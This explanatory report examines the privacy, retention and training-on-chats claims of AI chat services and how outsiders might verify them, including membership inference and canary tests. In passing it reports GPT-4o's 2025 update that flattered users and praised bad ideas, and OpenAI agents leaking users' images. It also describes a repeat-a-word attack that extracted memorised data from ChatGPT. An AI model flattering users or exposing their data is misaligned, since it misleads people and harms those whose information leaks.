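# Privacy and data-use claims of AI chat services, and whether they can be verified

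## What a privacy promise about AI chats says, and who could check it

AI chat services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer messages that people type into a web page or an app. The language models mostly run on computers that the company offering the service (the provider) owns or rents, so the message leaves the user's device. In privacy policies, help pages and settings, providers state how long they keep a chat (retention), whether they train later models on it, whether staff may read it, and whether the stored text stays tied to the account, device or person it came from (account linkage). People often decide how much to tell these services about illness, money and family based on these statements, nearly all of which concern computers they will never see.

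### The path of one message

Text can be copied before the user presses send. The chat page is a program running in the browser, and it may include code from other companies. Browser extensions the user installed years ago and forgot may also see the text. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, gives the example of Grammarly, a writing checker that has gradually become an AI product and that collects and stores much of what people type while using it.

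Encryption protects the message from eavesdroppers as it crosses the internet, but that protection ends at the provider's machines. Some of those machines may belong to contractors. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, lists hosting, cloud and content-delivery firms among the recipients of personal data. The login ties the message to an account. One server receives the request and another feeds the text to the chips that run the model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls them the API server and the inference server. The text usually includes earlier turns of the conversation, because the model retains nothing between replies. The inference server needs the text in readable form. Cryptographic methods exist for computing on text that the computer cannot read, but Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*,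 judge that they require too much computation for normal use.

In a Brave podcast interview, *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Ken Liu of Stanford and Erik Chi of the University of Michigan described what happens to a prompt after a user sends it. They said the provider stores it in plain text. A classifier, a program that sorts texts by whether they look harmful, checks it, and staff can read it if the company wants them to. A memory feature may then send the finished chat to another model, which writes a summary and adds it to a running description of the account holder. Liu and Chi are outsiders and build a rival service, so their account deserves some caution, but OpenAI confirms much of it in its policy. The company monitors content for misuse, may train on chats unless the user opts out, and personalises advertisements for people on its Free and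 Go plans. If the user brings in search or shopping partners, those partners also receive information.

Backups and safety records tend to be kept longest. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a survey of privacy risks around language models, found that Google could take two months to delete a chat and could keep encrypted backups for six months. At that time, Anthropic kept chats that its classifiers had flagged for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

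### Five promises

AI chat providers make five separate privacy promises, each covering a different part of the path a user's data takes. Users tend to read the word "private" as a single promise.

"Not kept" covers the chat history, logs and backups. "Not used for training" covers only the datasets the provider uses to build later models. "Not read by people" still allows classifiers to process everything. "Not linked to the account" covers the label on a stored record. "Not used for profiling" covers inferences drawn from chats. Without that promise, a provider could infer from a chat that someone is pregnant or in debt, store the inference in a memory summary or an advertising system, and then delete the chat.

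A provider can keep one privacy promise without making any others. Google does not train its models on temporary chats, which stay out of the user's chat history. But according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it keeps them with the user's account for 72 hours and may still use human reviewers for safety purposes. A small action by the user can also cancel a promise. Mireshghallah and Li quote OpenAI terms under which clicking "thumbs up" could release the whole conversation for training, even if the user had opted out. Deleting a chat also has no effect on a model that has already trained on it.

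### What each wording leaves behind

Suppose a night nurse at her town's only animal hospital asks a chatbot whether her manager may move her to day shifts after finding out that she takes lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. She has a paid account, so the provider receives the text of her question along with an account number, which leads to her email address and payment record. It also receives a cookie, the small file by which a site recognises a returning browser, and an IP address, which points to her internet connection and rough location. The provider adds the time and a chat identifier, under which it files the conversation. Signing out removes only some of this data. Google still processes the IP address and browser type of people who use Gemini without an account.

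Providers use four common phrases to describe what they do with such a bundle. The table shows what remains of the nurse's message under each, using the strict European definition of "anonymised".

| What travels | "Disconnected from your account" | "De-identified" | "Anonymised" | "Unlinkable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | gone from this copy | gone | gone | never arrives with the chat |
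| Email, payment record | out of reach from this copy | gone | gone | never arrive with the chat |
| Cookie, IP address | may remain | should go | gone | provider sees only an intermediary's address |
| Chat identifier, time | may remain | may remain | only if they help nobody to find her | a fresh identifier; time of arrival |
| Text | remains | remains, perhaps without names | only if nobody can trace it to her | arrives in full |

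Google says Gemini chats are "disconnected from your account" before it passes them to outside reviewers. This removes the link to the nurse's name, but the reviewers' copy still mentions the lithium, the night shifts and the animal hospital, and Google may store her language, device type and location with it. The original stays in her history under her name until she or an automatic timer deletes it, so anyone with access to both copies could quickly match them by searching for the sentence. Users may not expect that Google keeps the reviewed copy when the nurse clears her history, because that copy is no longer linked to her account. Google can keep it for up to three years. OpenAI makes a similar exception to deletion for chats it has already de-identified for use in improving its models.

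In everyday use, "de-identified" means that the provider has removed direct identifiers such as the name and account number, though the text may still reveal the writer. California's privacy statute has a stricter definition, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), which covers only information that nobody could reasonably link to a particular consumer. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, bind every recipient by contract, and publicly commit not to re-identify anyone. The legal definition therefore depends partly on a promise. OpenAI qualifies that promise with "unless required by law", whereas the statute's own exception allows a company only to test whether its de-identification works. With its text intact, the nurse's question would be unlikely to meet the definition, whatever the provider had promised.

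"Anonymised" matters most legally, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July 2026. Under the draft, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in reality but need not be zero. The board proposes three tests. "No Record Isolation" requires that the data contain no combination of attributes unique to one individual. The nurse's record fails this test, since her town has one animal hospital and few people work its nights. "No Linkage" requires that no one could join the record to other information, such as a staff list. Even a probable match counts, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). "No Inference" requires that the data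 allow no specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual, which here would be her diagnosis. Data that fail a test may still count as anonymous under the draft, but the company must analyse them further.

The EDPB also insists on asking for whom the data are anonymous, because someone who holds the key may be able to identify a person from a record that means nothing to a stranger. The board judges a contractor that rates chats on a provider's behalf from the provider's standpoint, so if the provider can still identify the nurse, the contractor is handling her personal data too. The board is wary of companies that argue they have no motive to identify people, since motives change and people can be identified by accident. It also wants companies to avoid describing data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" while individuals remain identifiable. A statistic, such as the number of chats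 about shift work in a month, passes the three tests more easily.

In an "unlinkable" service, as Liu defines it, whoever runs the model cannot connect a query to the person who sent it or to that person's other queries. The intermediary that makes this possible must not learn who sent what either. This differs from de-identification, in which the provider already holds the identifying record and could skip the step or reverse it, because an unlinkable service never gives the provider that connection.

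Neither measure removes the text. Liu distinguishes two kinds of sensitive prompt by whether the text itself identifies the writer. A question about where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto is sensitive only if the provider knows who is asking, because many people could have sent it. A CV followed by an hour of therapy talk identifies its author even with no account attached. The nurse's message is closer to the second kind, though leaving out the animal hospital would bring it much closer to the first. Pham and colleagues tested how often a provider could recognise writers from their prompts alone, and found that it often could for some groups of users.

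### Why the user cannot check

The nurse can test whether a feature works by using it, but a claim that something does not happen is much harder to test. To confirm that no copy of her question exists, she would have to look everywhere a copy could be, including logs, backups and a contractor's laptop, and keep looking, because a copy made tomorrow would also break the promise. Checking the original would not help, because copying leaves no mark on it. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026), a paper on private use of cloud-hosted models, describes ordinary access as a black box in which users cannot see what happens while the model runs.

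Users can't tell from the screen whether a provider has erased a deleted chat or only hidden it, because the chat disappears from the sidebar either way. For this reason, Liu calls incognito modes a feature of the interface rather than something a company can prove. Privacy laws in some places let users request a copy of their data, but the provider runs the search, and a search under a user's name won't find records the provider has unlinked from their account.

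Outside evidence can show that a provider broke a privacy promise, but users can't confirm from the outside that it kept one, because an honest provider and a careful dishonest one look the same to them. A leaked log can show that a promise was false. So can a canary, a unique random string that a user plants in a chat, if a later model repeats it. An honest company may also make a false promise because it is mistaken about its own systems, for example if an engineer turned on a debugging log and forgot about it.

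### Four kinds of backing

The most common support for a privacy claim is a written promise or a contract. It creates liability, which gives the company a reason to keep its word, and it lets a regulator or court later compare what the company said with what it did. It is also the easiest kind of support to change. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users reported them. It then began training on them unless users opted out, and according to Mireshghallah and Li, it extended retention from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out. Even careful reading of the policies has limits. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Jennifer King and her colleagues at Stanford examined 28 documents from six US companies and concluded that the policies lack essential information about what the companies do.

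Businesses can negotiate firmer terms, such as zero data retention, a contractual promise to delete prompts and replies once the model has answered. The California statute requires a company's agreements with its contractors to let it monitor their compliance, through reviews, scans or audits at least once a year, but the person who typed the chat has no such contractual right. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal one, because parties can revise or ignore a contract. It accepts such bans only as a complement to technical measures.

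Traffic observed from the user's side is better evidence, but it covers less. Ordinary browser tools can record every request that a chat page makes and which company receives it. If the page sends a chat's title to an advertising firm, the recording shows it, whatever the privacy policy says. This method can catch a third-party tracker, which is code that reports the visit to another company, but it can't show whether the provider keeps chats, trains on them or has people review them.

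Outsiders with legal power can inspect a company's internal systems. Courts can demand records and question staff under oath. The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) provide for sworn complaints to the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, and for investigations and audits by the agency. They also require yearly cybersecurity audits of businesses whose data processing poses a significant risk, and risk assessments that businesses submit to the agency. But an inspector sees only particular systems during a particular period, and the public learns only what the inspector publishes. Legal power can also work against users' privacy. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as Mireshghallah and Li recount.

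A company can make a stronger privacy promise if its system is designed to prevent it from doing what it promises not to do. In a design Anthropic has described for its inference servers, only a small loader program, running inside a protected environment, can decrypt a prompt and pass it to the chips. The rest of the server's software, which is larger and changes often, never handles readable text. An outsider would then need to examine one short program instead of a whole company. Users could check that this program is the one in operation through remote attestation, a signed hardware report of which software a distant machine is running. Blind signatures offer similar protection for payment by letting a service accept a valid token without recognising who bought it. Users of such designs must still trust someone, such as the chip maker or, where the protection depends on an intermediary,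 that firm. Pham and colleagues point out that people who send prompts through an anonymising proxy must trust, without formal proof, that the proxy does not mishandle them.

The most drastic design removes the provider by running the model on the user's own computer. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) finds that the prompt still passes through model-loading code, parsers, working memory, application storage and a serving interface that several programs may share. Any of these can expose the prompt, although the user is free to inspect the machine they run on.

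## What the large providers' policies say about storing and linking chats

Few users read the policies in which providers make these promises. Jennifer King's group at Stanford read them closely in 2025, and Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, did the same in early 2026 with a partly different set of companies.

### Two close readings

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for makers of the most advanced models. They collected each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and the documents it linked to, then opened new accounts to find others linked from the sign-up screens, chat pages and settings, for a total of 28 documents. They assessed these mainly against California's privacy statute, which requires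 a company to describe its data practices comprehensively in its policy. Team members marked up the passages by hand, and a colleague checked each person's work. They did not use language models for this because the models hallucinate.

King and colleagues found that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default, though the evidence is uneven. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in the chat window of its assistant, Nova. Under that notice, Amazon may review and keep conversations to improve its services, "including AI models". Other companies wrote only that they "may" train on chats. King and colleagues assume that a company does what it reserves the right to do unless it explicitly rules it out. This is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it does not establish that a company trained on any particular chat.

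King and colleagues had trouble finding the terms. OpenAI's were spread over at least six documents, and nearly every company disclosed practices in help pages that its main policy left out. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Companies usually didn't train on business customers' chats unless the customers opted in, which the researchers call a two-tiered system.

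In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies, help pages, on-screen warnings and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek, which he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. He set out the results in four tables, on training, human review, advertising and the sharing of chats with other companies. Where a document was vague, he recorded that as a finding instead of guessing. He left out business accounts, voice modes and users under 18. He also left out Copilot and Meta AI because Microsoft and Meta build them into larger products.

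All five services allow some use of chats for improvement unless the user changes a setting or picks a special mode. DeepSeek's policy mentions a right to opt out, but Christakis found no clear description of where the setting is or what it covers. On X, Musk's social network, users can stop Grok from training on their conversations. But X's January 2026 terms of service count prompts and replies as user content and give X a licence to use them "for any purpose", which Christakis thinks weakens the opt-out.

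Every provider also reserves the right to have people read chats. Google's privacy help page warns users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis singles out Google for this, but OpenAI makes a similar request on one of its own help pages. He also found that all five companies promise not to sell chats, but that users usually cannot learn which contractors receive readable text.

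Neither King's group nor Christakis examined a server, so they could establish what a company has reserved the right to do, and sometimes that it contradicts itself, but not what it does with a stored chat. Christakis also asked the five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas would leak from a chat to other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out or withholding the key idea. He does not count the answers as evidence about the companies, because chatbots invent facts about their own data handling too.

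### The terms side by side

The ChatGPT row in the table below draws on OpenAI's help pages *Data controls in ChatGPT*, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* as they stood in October and November 2026. The Gemini row follows Google's notice of 26 October 2026. The Claude row combines Anthropic's retention page of July 2026 with older pages that agree with what Christakis recorded in February. The Copilot and Meta AI rows give the terms of May 2025 as King and colleagues recorded them, and both companies may have changed them since.

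| Service | Training on chats | Ordinary retention | Reviewed or flagged chats | Temporary chat | Words on account linkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | on; users can turn it off and keep their history | until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | no fixed period | up to 30 days; no training | "de-identified and disassociated from your account" |
| Gemini | on while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months; users can choose 3, 36 or no limit | reviewed: up to 3 years, even after deletion | 72 hours, stored with the account; no training | "disconnected from your account before being sent to service providers" |
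| Claude | on unless the user declines | up to 5 years in training systems, or up to 30 days if the user declines | flagged: up to 2 years for the text, 7 for the safety scores | stays out of the history; no training | "in a de-identified format" |
| Copilot (May 2025) | on; opt-out available | not indefinite | no period recorded | none recorded | removes "information that may identify you" before training |
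| Meta AI (May 2025) | on; no clear opt-out | "as long as we need it" | no period recorded | none recorded | none found |

The phrases in the last column apply only to copies the provider makes for reviewers or for training, not to the chat in the user's own history.

### What Google disconnects, and for whom

While Keep activity is on, Google selects some chats for human review. Reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, wrong or harmful and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. In its March 2025 notice, Google said it disconnected chats from users' accounts "before reviewers see or annotate them", and it counted outside companies among the reviewers. By May 2026, as the table shows, Google promised only to disconnect chats before sending them to service providers.

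The newer sentence covers less. Google still describes its reviewers as "including" people from service providers, which implies that some are its own staff. If an employee read a chat that was still linked to the user's account, that would have broken the March 2025 promise but would not break the current one. Users cannot tell whether Google changed its practice or only the wording.

Google made a similar edit about temporary chats. In May it warned that reviewers might read chats for protection even when Keep activity was off. In October it revised that sentence to mention temporary chats explicitly. The practice may again be older than the wording, since Google had already reserved the right to use temporary chats to protect itself, its users and the public.

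Google also tells users that their settings do not control whether it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. In Europe, at least, "anonymised" has a legal meaning, so a regulator could ask Google to show that the data qualify.

Disconnecting a chat from the user's account does little to hide names in the text. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contractors reviewing Meta AI chats. The contractors said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chat material they received.

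### How ChatGPT's temporary chats stay linked

ChatGPT users choose whether to personalise a temporary chat when they start it. A personalised chat can use ChatGPT's stored memories of the user but doesn't add to them. An unpersonalised one doesn't use memories or custom instructions. OpenAI may still use information from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even in an unpersonalised chat or when the user has turned memory off. This means it must still be able to link those conversations to the user.

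OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether temporary chats use memories. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says they don't. Users can test this by asking ChatGPT to remember an odd fact, then opening a personalised temporary chat and asking for it.

Copies of ordinary chats that OpenAI has "de-identified and disassociated" survive deletion. OpenAI gives no deadline for making these copies and no list of what it removes from them, saying only that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. A user who left training on for a week and then turned it off cannot find out which of that week's chats OpenAI had copied.

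### Claude's 30 days or five years

Christakis notes that Anthropic's earlier practice of not training on chats by default had been a selling point for people who cared about privacy. When Anthropic (2025) announced the change, existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms and choose whether to allow training on their chats (Christakis gives the deadline as 28 September). After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Christakis describes the training switch as on by default, so a user who accepted the terms without changing it agreed to training.

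The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. Adding one line to an old conversation brought it under the current setting.

Christakis objects that tying retention to the training choice makes users decide two things at once, and recommends separating them. Users keep some control, because deleting a conversation overrides the five-year retention period.

Anthropic's 30-day limit cannot cover every copy of a chat, because a user who has declined training can still open one from months earlier. Christakis reads the limit as covering back-end systems, separate from the history that the user sees. Anthropic does use the words "back-end storage systems", but doesn't make clear which copies those include. Its promise about deletion is clearer. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the history at once and from back-end storage within 30 days.

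The providers also differ on whether an opt-out covers past chats. Anthropic promises not to use "previous or new chats" for future training once the user turns the setting off. OpenAI and Google promise this only for new conversations. Christakis adds that Anthropic's opt-out does not stop training runs already under way, and that chats flagged by its safety classifiers may still be used to train those classifiers.

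### One click on a thumb

According to OpenAI's help pages, rating a response up or down still overrides a user's opt-out from training. If a night nurse turned training off, asked about her shifts and her lithium, and then clicked thumbs up because the answer was clear, OpenAI could train on the conversation, including the part about lithium.

Christakis found the same rule at xAI, which explains it on a help page but not next to the opt-out switch. He counts at least two providers that do this, and Google does it too. If a user sends feedback while Keep activity is off, Google also collects the user's chats from the last 24 hours, which may include conversations unrelated to the feedback. Trained staff review this material, and Google may use it to develop its models. Google keeps the reviewed material for up to three years, unlinked from the user's account. When a Claude user clicks to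 give feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years.

A thumbs down is useless to an engineer who cannot see the reply and what led to it, and Google says the law sometimes requires it to review reported problems. These reasons explain why a company needs to read the conversation, but not why it should train on it when the user has opted out. Christakis proposes that a feedback click should not override an opt-out, or that the service should at least show an unavoidable warning first.

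OpenAI has another exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work. When someone uses one of these programmes, Daybreak, on a personal account, OpenAI may train on content from those sessions even with the setting off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

### Exceptions for safety and law

Every provider keeps some chats longer than its normal period, and the length of the extension varies widely. Anthropic gives exact limits, listed in the table, and what it keeps longest is numerical scores, not the conversations themselves. OpenAI may keep content from a banned account longer than usual to protect its services, but doesn't say how long. Google keeps some data longer when it finds this necessary for "legitimate business or legal purposes", and keeps certain records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until the person deletes their whole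 Google account.

The exceptions also determine who can read a chat. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read chats for four purposes: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these purposes. The company says it monitors and logs all access, which would give an investigator records to examine.

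A legal demand can suspend a deletion promise, as the 2025 preservation order did. That order arose from a lawsuit by the New York Times, whose demand OpenAI called sweeping and unnecessary. OpenAI's privacy policy also says it may share personal data, without a court order, with governments, "industry peers" or other third parties if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms.

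Retention of chats for safety purposes has been growing. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies for its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Even businesses can't have this data deleted immediately. The change didn't affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their chats for safety.

### Why providers keep and link chats

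The simplest reason to store chats and link them to an account is to provide a chat history. For someone to start a conversation on a laptop and continue it on a phone, the provider must store the text and know that both devices belong to the same account. This justifies storing and linking chats, but not training on them. ChatGPT users can turn training off and keep their history. Google uses one setting for both, so Gemini users who refuse training lose their saved chats and the connection to services such as Google Workspace. Christakis sees this as a design choice that pushes people to accept training for the sake of convenience.

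Detecting abuse is a better argument for linking chats to accounts in particular, because a prompt that looks harmless alone can look suspicious among a hundred from the same account. Christakis describes how Anthropic condenses individual conversations into account-level summaries to find patterns such as automated influence campaigns, which it could not do if it discarded the link at once. This purpose alone doesn't determine how long the link should last, since Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and OpenAI for up to 30 days. According to Christakis, Anthropic keeps safety scores for seven years to track whether a classifier's rate of alarms changes over time, which would not by itself require an account number on each score.

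Providers also keep data for more routine reasons. Google keeps temporary chats partly in case a system fails. OpenAI keeps payment records for accounting and a record of each erasure request to verify that it has complied.

Of the reasons the providers give, King and colleagues question training most. OpenAI says that training on people's conversations makes its models more accurate and safer, and King and colleagues quote Microsoft as saying that varied conversations help Copilot serve regional languages and cultures. They do not dispute that the data are useful, but they object that the companies describe the benefits without the risks, and that OpenAI's label for the training switch, "Improve the model for everyone", appeals to users' guilt. The exemption for business customers shows that a provider can run the service without training on a customer's chats.

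In Europe a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Google relies on its contract with the user for answering questions, on consent for features such as memory, and on "legitimate interests" for developing its models. A company relying on legitimate interests does not need consent, but those interests must not override the user's rights, and the user can object to the processing.

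### Which clauses could turn out to be false

Some clauses are exact enough for an insider to check against a database. Google says it widens a user's location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with a chat. Anyone with access to one stored record and a map of users could check this. The retention limits for temporary chats, 72 hours for Gemini and 30 days for ChatGPT, are almost as clear, but their exceptions make them harder to check. If a temporary ChatGPT chat leaked on day 40, OpenAI could reply that it had kept the chat for safety or legal reasons, and only someone with access to internal records could tell whether that was true.

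Providers could also break unconditional promises, such as to honour an opt-out or not to train on temporary chats, and outsiders would rarely be able to tell.

Other clauses are worded so loosely that they would be true almost whatever the company did. A provider that says it "may" train on chats is accurate whether or not it does. Meta says it keeps data only as long as it needs to, but Meta decides how long that is. OpenAI's statement that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data would be true even if it removed only one phone number. "De-identified" is somewhat firmer because a regulator can compare the data with California's definition, whereas "disconnected from your account" has no such definition.

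In its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), OpenAI says it received 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide during 2024 and completed 739,248 of them "in whole or in part". These are OpenAI's own counts, and the second combines full and partial deletions, so a user whose request is among the 739,248 cannot tell from the figure whether OpenAI deleted everything or only some of it.

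## Whether a user can tell that a chat was used for training

Some providers have said publicly that they train on chats, beyond reserving the right to do so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical report on the model released in May 2025, lists data from users who had agreed to training among the sources of its training data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, also lists information that its users provide.

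OpenAI made the most detailed admission of training on user feedback after a faulty update. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Clicks in ordinary chats had therefore helped change how the model spoke to everyone, though no single user could have identified the effect of their own click.

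OpenAI also gives free daily usage to eligible developers who call its models from their own software and agree to share that traffic. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote on X in September 2026 that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, and that every company making such models does the same.

### How a chat becomes training data

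*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues, gives an unusually clear account of how OpenAI used people's prompts to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI collected prompts that people had typed into a test page for developers, removed near-duplicates by looking for long shared openings, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and filtered personal details out of the training set.

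The team first trained the model on example answers that hired labellers had written for about 13,000 prompts, some of which the labellers had also written. Labellers then ranked several of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which reply people will prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts from users and the reward model scored its answers. Providers publish much less about their current methods, which work on a far larger scale.

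In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays outside workers to read users' chats. According to Vlk, in *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*, the programme is called Project Lily, and the workers rate the model's answers in chats that OpenAI has anonymised but that still contain sensitive details. Users also do some of this rating, and Mireshghallah and Li point out that when ChatGPT shows two replies and asks which is better, choosing one also hands over the conversation.

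The trace a chat leaves in a model depends on how the company uses it. Suppose the night nurse who asked about her shifts and her lithium left the training setting on. If the provider trains a model to predict her words, the model may later reproduce some of them. If the provider uses only her rating, the model may learn to answer employment questions more clearly, and her mention of lithium need not enter it at all. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, drew a similar distinction on X in September 2026. He called training on users' own words improper because of the high risk that the model would repeat them. He wrote that turning users' sessions into practice tasks carries a low risk of repetition but can still extract a customer's know-how.

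This makes the question "did you train on my chat?" ambiguous. A company could truthfully say that it had not trained any model on the nurse's text even if it had used her conversation to score replies.

### Mathematicians who asked

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent almost a year on equations that describe fluids and put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether such equations can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking the company whether the model had trained on their sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff told him that the model had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and got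 no answer.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but said it "cannot rule out" the possibility. A day later, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

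Both statements could be true. The two months go back only to early July, and the project began long before that. OpenAI did not publish its grounds for the second statement. It had offered to show the pair every prompt it had used, but the prompts would show only what its researchers asked the agents to do, not what the model had learned earlier. Comparing the proofs doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and that the pair and OpenAI's agents proved different results on a related fluid problem. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no proof that the private drafts were used to train the model, and Buckmaster said he did not know and was not accusing anyone.

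Two days after the announcement, heise online's *Streit um KI-Beweise* (2026) reported that Andreas Thom, a mathematics professor in Dresden, was asking a similar question. Thom works on non-sofic groups, a class of infinite objects. He and his colleagues had talked to ChatGPT about their research before OpenAI announced a result in the field, which the company acknowledged drew heavily on his published work with Gábor Kun. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, Thom noticed that OpenAI knew in detail methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising route to a solution. He asked two of its researchers whether his chats could have been in the training data, and he says they replied only about direct access. He also says he had left training on his chats turned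 on until late June.

Thom objects that de-identification removes the name from a mathematical idea but leaves the idea. De-identification also makes his question harder to answer, because OpenAI can no longer look up his chats by account. But if the company has kept its training data, it could search for a distinctive formula from his conversations. He wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant datasets, which no outsider can do.

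### Guessing from the model's behaviour

When a company doesn't answer, an outsider can try membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probabilities of the words in its training texts. The tester measures the probability the model gives the whole text. If this probability is unusually high compared with that of similar texts, the tester guesses that the developer trained on the text.

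Researchers grade these tests by how often they score a text from the training data above one from outside it, so a coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues tried several tests on Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. Most did barely better than a coin flip. The team attributes this to developers training on enormous collections with only a few passes over each text, and to the considerable overlap between texts inside and outside the collection.

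A stronger method is to train many smaller models, some with the text and some without, and see which group the suspect model resembles. Jamie Hayes and colleagues did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using a great deal of computation and models of up to a billion parameters. Under realistic training conditions, the method scored below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For many individual texts, repeating the training with different random choices could reverse the result. The researchers also controlled the training, which no ChatGPT user does.

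Jie Zhang and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To accuse a company, a tester must know how often the test gives a false alarm, which means running it on models that are identical except that they never trained on the text. Nobody outside the company can build a second ChatGPT that lacks only one user's chat. Testers instead use texts they believe the developer did not train on, such as articles written after the model's training ended, but these differ from the older texts in other ways too. A program that looks only at the dates mentioned in an article can often tell the two groups apart without using the model, so a high score may show only that the test has learned to tell old articles from new ones.

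Zhang and colleagues accept that this objection does not apply when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, because coincidence is not a plausible explanation. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to produce such passages by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They collected more than 10,000 for about $200, and 404 Media reported that the output included private information. The researchers confirmed the passages by finding the same text in a huge collection of web pages. A private chat has no public copy, so a stranger who saw the nurse's sentences in a model's output could not confirm their source this way.

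Other leaks are weaker evidence of training. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked ChatGPT users' images. Webrazzi's *OpenAI ajanları, ChatGPT kullanıcılarına ait 53 görseli internete sızdırdı* (2026) reports that there were 53 images and that the agents were in a research environment. So users' uploads had reached OpenAI's research environment, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI trained a model on them.

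### A canary test, worked through

Zhang and colleagues also accept a test with canaries, which are strings planted in the data, if the tester chooses them at random. The random choice provides the missing comparison. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had used canaries in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) to measure how much a model memorises.

Suppose the nurse writes down 1,000 sentences that differ only in a number, from "The spare clarinet is in locker 000" to "The spare clarinet is in locker 999". A random number generator gives her 417. With the training setting on, she types that sentence into one chat and never mentions the other 999. She also emails the list and the chosen number to a friend, so that she can prove she didn't choose 417 after seeing the result. When the provider releases a new model, she gets the probability it assigns to each of the 1,000 sentences and sorts them from most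 to least likely.

If the provider never trained on a user's chat, the model's ranking of the 1,000 possible sentences doesn't depend on which one she drew. The model may well rank some numbers higher than others, perhaps 123 or 007, but the chance that she drew the top-ranked sentence is still 1 in 1,000, and the chance that she drew one of the top 50 is 5%. She doesn't need to know how the model works to calculate this. If she plants two canaries from separate lists, the chance that both rank first without training is one in a million.

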